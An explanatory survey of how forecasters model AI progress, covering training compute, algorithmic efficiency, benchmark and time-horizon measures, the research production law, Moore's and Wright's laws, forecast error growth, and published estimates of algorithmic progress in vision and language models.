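# Models of AI progress and the choice of variables to extrapolate

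## The quantities that models of AI progress use

A model of AI progress is a quantitative account of how the abilities of AI systems change over time. Forecasters use such models to estimate when AI will be able to do some kind of work, or how capable it will be in a given year. In most of these models, the forecaster chooses a few measurable quantities, such as the amount of computation used to train a system or the system's score on a test, fits a curve or a set of equations to their past values, and extrapolates to future years.

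The choice of quantities can move a forecast by years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates when AI will complete software tasks that take a skilled person a month, with a 50% success rate. Extending the past trend in task length by date gives 2029. Tying the same trend to OpenAI's projection of its own computing budget gives 2033.

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, made an early case for modelling AI progress formally. People were then debating mass unemployment and runaway machine intelligence using assumptions about the pace of AI progress that were rarely specific enough to check. Researchers compared systems on standard tests called benchmarks, but a benchmark result describes the state of the art at only one moment. Brundage wanted dynamic models, with time or research effort as a variable, that forecasters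 could extrapolate. The models would include computer hardware as an explicit independent variable, with scenarios for its uncertain future, as well as data availability and a measure of human effort such as quality-adjusted research years. Brundage also proposed comparing these variables with the historical rate of progress to find out which of them drove it.

Brundage also pointed out that better hardware advances AI in two ways. Faster machines make a given algorithm perform better, and they let researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Later modellers expressed this as an equation. Brundage called for fitted equations but did not include any in his paper.

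Brundage later scored his own AI forecasts and got a Brier score of 0.22. (The Brier score is the average squared error of a probability forecast. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.) He did best in areas he knew well and where he had numbers to extrapolate, and worse where he had relied on a few optimistic experts or on the "hotness" of a subfield. One person's record is weak evidence, but it agrees with the reviews his 2015 paper cites, which found that quantitative technology forecasts generally beat qualitative ones and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones.

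### Inputs and outputs

Inputs are what developers put into making AI systems. Outputs are what the systems can then do or earn.

Forecasters use training compute (C) more than any other input. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Experiment compute (E) is the compute that developers use for research runs, which include trial versions, tests of new methods and abandoned attempts. Experiment compute is larger than training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

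Other inputs are harder to count. Public figures usually give a company's total headcount rather than its number of researchers. For data, meaning the text, worked examples and practice tasks from which models learn, Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what companies spend. They found none for inference compute in research, which is the compute a company uses to run finished AI systems as research assistants. Money covers all the other inputs, but a dollar does not buy a fixed amount of research, because computation gets cheaper quickly while wages do not. Converting spending into research effort therefore requires a price index, and no existing index is suitable.

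The simplest output is a benchmark score, typically the percentage of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one estimate of a model's general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time skilled people need, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. At that probability, a model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Two less direct outputs are the revenue of AI companies and coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. Both can also become inputs, since revenue pays for chips and uplift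 lets existing staff get more done.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A model's capabilities depend on more than its training compute, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability has fallen since a reference year. For example, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, matching its accuracy at predicting text in 2026 took about 1/700 of the training compute needed in 2019, so A was about 700. Forecasters call the growth of A algorithmic progress. The name is a little misleading, since much of the gain may come from better data, as Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

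Effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, C. It is the training compute a developer would have needed to get an equally capable model with the methods of the reference year. If a laboratory's training compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Suppose the laboratory trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in the reference year, when A is 1. Two years later it uses 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and A is 9, so effective compute is 1.44 × 10^27 FLOP. This is 144 times the starting figure, with a factor of 16 from more computation and a factor of 9 from better methods.

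These rates are realistic. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, and rounds the product from 11.25 down to 10.

The multiplication assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case where this fails. Let capability equal min(A, C) × C, where A is the level of algorithms and C is compute. While A is smaller than C, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds C, further improvements have no effect until the developer adds compute. The assumption may also fail in practice, though less severely. Ho describes experiments in which researchers trained an older and a newer design at several sizes and found that the newer one saved proportionally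 more compute at larger sizes, though he does not regard these results as decisive.

Nobody observes A directly either. Forecasters usually calculate it as the part of a capability gain that extra compute does not explain, much as economists calculate productivity from the growth that labour and capital do not explain. Any error in measuring compute or capability therefore becomes part of the estimate of A.

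### Logarithms and exponential trends

On an ordinary chart, a quantity that grows twelvefold a year looks flat and then almost vertical. Forecasters therefore plot its logarithm, so that equal distances on the axis represent equal multiples. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Logarithms also turn products into sums. In the example above, compute adds 0.60 a year to the base-10 logarithm of effective compute and efficiency adds 0.48, for a total of 1.08, so efficiency accounts for about 44 per cent of the growth.

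Writing the growth rate g as a natural logarithm is convenient in equations. A quantity that triples every year has g = ln 3, or about 1.10. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g. In the example, the doubling time is six months for training compute, between seven and eight months for efficiency, and a little over three months for effective compute.

When both axes of a graph are logarithmic, the slope is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 per cent change in another. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute is about 0.45, meaning that 1 per cent more compute raises the time horizon by about 0.45 per cent if the algorithms stay the same.

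An exponential trend assumes that the quantity will multiply by the same factor next year as it did last year, however large it has become. There is no mathematical reason why this must hold. If rising budgets drive much of the growth, the trend lasts only as long as budgets keep rising at the same rate. Errors in the estimated growth rate also compound. If effective compute could be growing either 5-fold or 20-fold a year, its growth over five years could be anywhere from about 3,000-fold to 3.2 million-fold. The main alternative to exponential growth is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with the quantity. A hyperbolic curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic chart and, taken literally, reaches infinity at a finite date.

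A logarithm makes sense only for a quantity with a true zero. FLOP and minutes have one, but the ECI does not. Its zero and unit are conventions, and Epoch AI has already changed them once, which moved GPT-5's score from 2.7 to 150. Forecasters therefore plot the ECI on a linear axis, where it has risen roughly in a straight line, and plot the time horizon on a logarithmic one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the gentle ECI line and the steep time-horizon curve show essentially the same trend with the vertical axis transformed, because the horizon behaves roughly like 10 raised to a multiple of a model's total score on METR's tasks. If he is right, the difference between linear ECI growth and exponential time-horizon growth comes from the scales and reveals little about AI.

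### Regression and dynamical models

A regression model predicts one quantity from others, or from the date, using a curve fitted to past data. The simplest kind uses only the date, for example by setting the logarithm of the time horizon equal to a + b × year. It requires no theory of progress and no data on inputs, but the forecaster has to assume that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it at the same pace.

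Much of the argument over such fits concerns trend breaks, dates at which the slope changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several candidate curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four capability metrics and compares how well they predict data outside the fit. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem in steps before they answer. Forecasters can also backtest a model by fitting it to data up to a past date and scoring its predictions against later data.

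Regression on inputs predicts progress from its supposed causes instead of the date. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) relates the output of AI research, Y, to computing capital, K, and the number of people in AI work, L, through what economists call the Cobb–Douglas production function, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where A is a catch-all for productivity. Doubling K alone multiplies output by 2^α. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* page describes a similar exercise, which divides the gains of leading models between extra training compute and better software. A forecaster can use such a model to estimate the effect of a chip shortage, which regression on the date does not allow, but must also forecast the inputs.

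A dynamical model is a set of equations for how quantities change over time, in which outputs can feed back into inputs. A forecaster can use one to represent AI systems that help build their successors. Past data constrain this part of the model least, since until recently AI did little of the research.

### The research production law

Many dynamical models have at their centre an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI it reads

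dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises. E is the research input, which Whitfill and colleagues measure by experiment compute, on the assumption that chips rather than people limit research. The constant k only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to doing more research at once. Doubling experiment compute doubles the speed if λ = 1, and raises it by less if λ is below 1, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If β were zero, a constant research effort would raise A by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster the effort must grow to maintain that percentage.

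Write g_A for the growth rate of A, which is dA/dt divided by A, and g_E for that of E. Dividing both sides of the law by A gives

g_A = k × A^(−β) × E^λ

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ × g_E − β × g_A

Suppose that E grows at a constant rate. Whenever g_A is smaller than (λ/β) × g_E, the right-hand side is positive and g_A rises. Whenever it is larger, g_A falls. So it settles where the right-hand side is zero:

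g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research input.

For example, if λ is 0.8, β is 1 and experiment compute quadruples every year, then g_E = ln 4 = 1.39, g_A = 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11, and A grows by a factor of e^1.11, or about 3, each year. If A starts slightly above or below this path, half of the gap closes in ln 2/(λ × g_E), or about seven and a half months. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate that the transition takes on the order of months, so they ignore it. If experiment compute only doubles each year, g_A halves and A grows 1.74-fold a year. If experiment compute stops growing, A still rises, but with β = 1 it rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant multiple. After five years, A is then about 6.5 times its starting value, compared with 256 times if experiment compute had kept quadrupling.

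Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β from two growth rates, using the long-run result that it equals g_A divided by the growth rate of research effort. They measure the growth of effort as the average growth of staff, experiment compute and inference compute, weighted by share of spending. They estimate that efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year, which gives a ratio of about 1.

So far E has come from outside the model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) instead takes E to be research labour and assumes that AI does all of it, which makes E proportional to A. For example, if the cost of running a model halves, a company can run twice as many automated researchers. Substituting this into the law makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ/β is above 1, every improvement speeds up the next one. The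 paper uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages over estimates for three subfields of AI. Each doubling of A then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times faster than at the start, provided that neither compute nor data limits it. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, as in the illustration above, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

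The data do not establish whether the value is above or below 1. The 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes 1.

### Choosing a variable

A variable used for extrapolation should be measurable and keep the same meaning throughout the series. It should not saturate, meaning that it stops distinguishing between strong models. It should also be closely tied to the causes of progress and hard to game. No variable in use has all of these properties.

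Training compute does well on most of these criteria. A FLOP means the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2012, the count has no ceiling, and developers have to spend money to raise it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), counts compute trends among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive signal, because they follow from the economics of hardware. Training compute does less well on measurement, since Cunningham and colleagues found little data on it for models after 2024. Its link to capability can also weaken. Ho observed for Epoch AI in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

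Benchmark scores are easy to measure and come closer to what people want to know, but they become less informative over time. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, and test questions leak into training data. Developers can also tune a model to the test in ways that do not carry over to real use. The time horizon partly avoids saturation because its unit, human working time, has no upper limit. But the METR tasks used to measure it do have a limit, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that models were saturating them by early 2026.

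Lewis worries that a change in the pace of benchmark scores may come from the tests rather than the models, because benchmark designers choose tasks that separate the models of the day. He suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon could be a measurement artefact common to the two, in which case neither confirms the other. He does not demonstrate this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat capability metrics as independent evidence when they agree.

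When several inputs have grown together, regression cannot separate their effects, a problem statisticians call collinearity. Suppose that training compute quadruples every year while the number of researchers and some output each double. The output may depend on compute alone, with an elasticity of 0.5, on researchers alone, with an elasticity of 1, or on both, with elasticities of 0.25 for compute and 0.5 for researchers. Each version fits the past perfectly. If compute then stops growing while the number of researchers keeps doubling, the first predicts no further progress, the second predicts the same growth as before, and the third predicts half the old growth rate.

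This is close to the real situation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and experiment compute at AI companies have each grown about threefold a year in recent years. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of λ/β have the same problem, because some gains attributed to research may have been possible only with rising compute. The true ratio under fixed compute would then be lower. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to test whether researchers can substitute for compute. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so automated researchers could speed up progress without more chips. But if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, compute may remain a binding limit.

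A longer series of the same kind would not help much, because the inputs would still be rising together. Data in which the inputs vary independently of time would help, such as results from a family of models that one developer trained with the same methods at different sizes. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of staff and compute to research teams. They concede that this would be expensive, and propose a cheap substitute, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

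## Past technologies: forecasting by date or by cumulative production

Most data series on AI progress cover only a few years, so the best evidence on extrapolating technological trends comes from older technologies. Companies and governments have recorded the costs of chemicals, transistors and solar panels for decades, long enough to backtest forecasts made many years ahead.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran such a backtest on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of annual records. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a transistor. They included a technology only if its record also gave the amount produced each year, because several of the laws they compared depend on production.

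### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by the same percentage every year:

y = B × e^(−mt)

Here y is the unit cost, t is the date, m is the rate of decline and B sets the starting level.

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. It relates cost to cumulative production x, the number of units ever made:

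y = B × x^(−w)

Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.33, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 per cent, however long it takes. The usual explanation is that producers learn by making things. Moore's law has no such mechanism, and its predicted progress depends only on time.

Nagy and colleagues also tested four other laws. One makes cost depend on annual production, as economies of scale would suggest, another is Wright's law with a one-year lag, and two each combine a pair of variables. For each technology, they took every possible starting year, fitted each law to the earlier data, and forecast the later costs. They measured each error as the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast, so a forecast of double the actual cost counted as much as a forecast of half of it. This gave 37,745 errors.

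Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. For all the laws compared, the square root of the absolute error grew roughly linearly with the number of years ahead, starting between 0.16 and 0.19 and rising by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. At the middle of those ranges, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty (2.6 to 3.7 across the full ranges). The choice of technology affected the error about ten times as much as the choice of law.

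One of the six laws, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, combined Moore's and Wright's laws by using both date and cumulative production as variables. Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison because it fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on later data. The two variables had risen together, so this was another case of the collinearity problem.

### Why the record cannot separate the two laws

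In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that Moore's and Wright's laws become the same law when production grows exponentially. Let cumulative production be

x = A × e^(gt)

Solving for the date gives t = ln(x/A)/g. Substituting this into Moore's law gives

y = B × e^(−m × ln(x/A)/g) = B × (x/A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the logarithm of price fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. The ratio is 0.38, the same as their direct estimate of w. Nagy and colleagues compared m/g with direct estimates of w for all 62 technologies and found that they nearly always agreed.

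AI forecasters have the same difficulty with release date and training compute. If a capability measure grows exponentially at rate h and training compute at rate c, the capability is proportional to compute raised to the power h/c. Forecasters can therefore fit the history of METR's time horizon equally well by release date or by compute.

Irregular production would help to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's, but cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out the irregularities. Lafond and colleagues show that if production grows by about 10 per cent a year with random fluctuations, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much. In their backtest on 51 technologies, forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better than those from Moore's, even though they used the actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know. For someone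 forecasting AI from compute, errors in projecting the compute could easily cancel so small an advantage.

The best evidence for separating the laws comes from the Second World War, when the war rather than falling prices determined demand for American military goods. Production rose and then fell, which INET Oxford, an economics research institute, describes as a rare chance to distinguish the effect of experience from that of time. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) uses a large collection of data on this production and finds that the two contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If AI behaves like wartime manufacturing, then when compute growth slows, a forecast by date alone will be too optimistic and a forecast by compute alone too pessimistic. The comparison is loose, since weapons factories and AI laboratories have little in common.

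Solar power may soon provide another test. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that if solar and wind deployment kept growing at its current rate, the two would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. The median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and 12 to 15 dollars under Wright's law with plausible deployment scenarios. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast and regard the choice between the laws as an open question.

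### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong an extrapolation by date is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

ln y_t = ln y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm changes each year by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n_t with standard deviation K. Each shock permanently shifts the level, whereas in an ordinary regression on the date, a shock in one year has no effect on later years.

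To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, multiplies the average by τ, and adds the result to the latest value. There are two sources of error. The τ future shocks each have variance K², which gives K²τ in total. The estimated drift has variance K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. The expected squared error is the sum:

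K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when τ = m, so a forecaster who looks further ahead than the record goes back is more uncertain about the trend than about future shocks. Because K also has to be estimated from the same few changes, Farmer and Lafond multiply the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which matters only for short records.

With K = 0.15, their estimate for solar panels, a ten-year forecast from a six-year record would typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.2. Six years of data give five yearly changes, so m = 5 and τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/5 = 30. The correction doubles this to 60. The square root of 60 is 7.7, multiplying by K gives 1.16, and e^1.16 is 3.2. With a thirty-year record, m = 29, and the same steps give a factor of 2.2.

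| Years ahead | Typical error factor, 6-year record | Typical error factor, 30-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, using six years of data for each forecast and looking up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of a good or bad year to follow another of the same kind. Doubling the squared errors raises the ten-year factor for the short record from 3.2 to about 5. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that actual renewable costs have since typically stayed within the method's 95 per cent intervals.

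The test somewhat favors extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster early in a technology's life would not know whether its costs would go on to show such improvement. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years, although few of their series were long enough to test this well.

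The important limit on AI series is their length in years. Switching from annual to quarterly data makes both τ and m four times as large and divides the variance of each shock by four, so K² × (τ + τ²/m) does not change. Dozens of model releases within three years improve the estimate of the noise but hardly improve the estimate of the drift. Extrapolating a three-year series five years ahead gives a squared error of 13.3K², more than 60 per cent of which comes from uncertainty about the trend. With a thirty-year record, the squared error is 5.9K².

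K is probably large for AI. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A quantity that doubles every year would have K of about 0.55. The central five-year forecast from the three-year series would then be 32-fold growth, with a typical error of a factor of about 7 in either direction. This is only an illustration, because Farmer and Lafond fitted the relation to unit costs, and measures of AI capability may be less noisy.

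More history helps only if the drift stays constant. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the errors kept shrinking as the record grew from four yearly changes to sixteen, which suggests that old data remained relevant. Forecasters who believe that AI progress accelerated in 2024 cannot assume the same of AI data. They would average two different trends if they kept the earlier data, and m would become very small if they discarded it.

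A trend in a total can also bend because its parts change at different rates. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4 per cent a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen over nearly three decades of data. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about 35 dollars per megawatt-hour, which a single exponential fitted to the total would miss. Effective compute is a product rather than a sum, so if one of its factors stopped growing, it would grow more slowly but not level off.

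### Five decades of AI research

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* finds that many measures of AI research have long grown exponentially at roughly constant rates, but that these rates differ widely. Papers and patents have doubled about every ten years, measures of performance, including the ratings of chess programs, every two and a half to three years, and computing power about every two years.

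One of the performance measures is the new Aggregate State of the Art (ASOTA) index, which combines results from 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets. It works like a stock market index. Each new record on a benchmark raises the index in proportion to the percentage improvement, and benchmarks with more entries count for more. New benchmarks can be added at any time, so the index can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate. Its growth rate depends on these conventions. For example, a rise in accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent counts as a 20 per cent improvement, while a rise from 98 to 99 per cent counts as about 1 per cent, although it halves the number of errors.

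To explain the different rates, the study uses the Cobb–Douglas production function from the previous section, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α). K, which earlier stood for the size of random shocks, is now computing capital, meaning the total speed of the computers in use. The study calculates it from American investment in computers, the price of computation and depreciation. L is the number of people working in the United States as computer scientists and systems analysts.

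The study takes α from economic accounts instead of fitting it to the AI series. In a competitive market, if managers choose the best mix of people and machines, the share of an industry's output that goes to wages equals 1 − α. In American research and development services that share was about 80 per cent in 2017, so α is about 0.2. Doubling the computers then raises output by 15 per cent, and doubling the staff raises it by 74 per cent. Using wage data avoids the collinearity problem, because the estimate does not depend on AI series that rose together. But the study applies a 2017 figure for all kinds of commercial research to five decades of AI.

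With α = 0.2, computing power that doubles every two years adds a tenth of a doubling to output each year, or one doubling every ten years. This growth alone matches the growth of papers and patents, without any growth in staff. The only number fitted to each AI series is its average level. The model accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in patents and 88 per cent in papers, but only 66 to 79 per cent in the performance measures. These percentages measure the fit to past data, and any two steadily rising series will fit each other fairly well.

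The main weakness is the assumption that AI receives a constant share of all computing power. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had revenue equal to 1 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 and 18 per cent in 2022, which suggests that AI's share grew substantially. The study also cites an estimate that the training compute of leading models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. If all the computing power used for AI research had grown that fast, the same α would give a doubling of output every two and a half years, close to the rate for the performance measures but far too fast for papers. AI's share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so its computing power cannot grow faster than the world's total indefinitely.

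## Algorithmic efficiency, estimated from released models and from retraining

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency, A, because there are no company records of it as there are for the falling cost of a transistor. Some compare models released over the years and estimate how much less compute the newer ones needed to match the older ones' performance. Others retrain old and new designs side by side. Comparisons of released models suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year. Retraining suggests that much of this fall comes from growth in compute and better training data, and less of it from new algorithms.

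### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, held capability fixed and measured compute. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of test images. They re-implemented later open-source classifiers and counted the floating-point operations (FLOP) each needed in training to reach that accuracy. AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. GoogLeNet (2014) took less than a quarter as much, and EfficientNet (2019) took about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, or 1/44 of AlexNet's total. The compute needed halved roughly every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.

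This follows the definition of A exactly, but for one task and one score. OpenAI's summary of the work lists other cases, with faster progress over shorter periods. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an earlier translation system with 61 times less compute three years later. AlphaZero matched the Go program AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less compute one year later. A retrained version of OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, needed 5 times less compute three months later. These gains equal yearly factors of about 4, 8 and 625. A yearly rate calculated from a few months of progress, like the last one, means little, and the newest data on language models have the same problem.

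Measuring against a fixed target also misses some progress. OpenAI pointed out that the first model to reach a capability may have made a previously infeasible computation possible, even if it still took a lot of compute. A measurement that begins with that model leaves out this gain.

The rate also depends on the target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that an easier or harder target could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by about a factor of ten. Progress looks slow with an easy target because an early design can reach it with only a little more compute than a later one. It looks fast with a hard target because the early design might need an almost unlimited amount.

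Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target accuracy by fitting a regression to more than a hundred published results on ImageNet, the image dataset Hernandez and Brown had used. In their model, accuracy depends on an effective data budget and an effective compute budget. The compute budget is a constant plus 0.159 × (year − 2012) plus 0.154 × ln(compute). One year of progress therefore had about the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. Their published estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halves every nine months (95 per cent interval 4 to 25 months), which is a factor of 2.5 a year.

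The rate of algorithmic progress is the effect of a year divided by the effect of compute, so an error in the effect of compute distorts the rate as much as an error in the effect of a year.

### The regression on language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to text. Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers. Each model had a loss on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or the Penn Treebank, which are standard text collections. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. About 231 models had all the data the regression needed: the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the amount of training text. Ho and colleagues then kept at most three models from any one paper, so that a single research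 group's results would not count as many independent observations, which removed about 50 more.

They started from a scaling law, a formula that other researchers had fitted to controlled experiments:

loss = a × N^(−p) + b × D^(−q)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, and a, b, p and q are constants. Larger models and more data both lower the loss, with diminishing returns. The original law also has a floor, a loss that no model could get below. Ho and colleagues generally set the floor to zero, because they could not estimate it from their data and its value hardly affected the estimated rate.

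To bring in algorithms, they assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful at a steady rate. After t years, N parameters do the work of N × e^(ut) parameters, and D tokens do the work of D × e^(vt) tokens. Substituting these into the law gives

loss = a × N^(−p) × e^(−put) + b × D^(−q) × e^(−qvt)

Differences in loss between large and small models of the same date determine p and q. Differences between old and new models of the same size determine the products pu and qv. Dividing each product by its exponent gives u and v. Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is

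g_A = u + v

and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(u + v) years.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula. They scored each version by how well it predicted each model's loss when that model was left out of the fit. Their preferred version has separate constants a and b for each text collection but the same exponents and rates for all three. Its predictions accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the left-out losses. It gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling all the versions gives a median of 7.5 months.

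The headline estimate is that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every eight months, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months. This is a factor of 2.8 per year, with an interval of about 1.5 to 64. Epoch AI's earlier summary of the work gave an interval of 5 to 14 months, which widened after an update to the data.

Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the pooled estimate puts A at about 22,000. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Training compute accounts for a little under two-thirds of this growth on a logarithmic scale. No pair of models in the data shows a saving close to 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that some improvements may work only at large scale, and that their results do not show that anyone could train a very small model to match a very large one.

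Their comparison of formulas on the released models also did not settle whether A depends on C. Their preferred formula assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Three others allowed different scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time, so that the savings could grow with scale. These predicted the left-out losses nearly as well, typically accounting for 88 to 91 per cent of the variation.

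### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The texts that Ho and colleagues used say little about mathematics, programming or reasoning, where recent models have improved most. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the loss with a single capability score that combines many benchmarks, the method behind the ECI. They assumed that

capability = s × ln C + h

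where s is the gain from extra compute and h is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated s first, from families of models that one developer had trained with the same methods at different sizes. Within a family h is constant, so this avoids part of the collinearity problem. Only three families had enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each, and the average slope was 0.168. With s known, they could calculate h for every other model. Among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

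The result is very sensitive to s, which enters the calculation twice. Suppose that capability rises by 0.55 a year, as it did among leading models, and that compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so that ln C rises by 1.5. If s is 0.20, compute accounts for 0.30 of the rise and algorithms for the other 0.25, which gives e^(0.25/0.20), or 3.5-fold a year. If s is 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.18 and algorithms for 0.37, which gives e^(0.37/0.12), or 22-fold. These are roughly the slopes of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, for which the Rosetta Stone paper reports 4-fold and 20-fold, within a full range of 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why the slope for Llama 3.1 was so low and trusted that estimate less, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

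The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with a benchmark index from the company Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, it took the successive models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The slope of each line gave the yearly rate at which the compute needed for that level fell. An average of these rates with subjective weights is about 60-fold a year, while the median of the same rates is 16-fold. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

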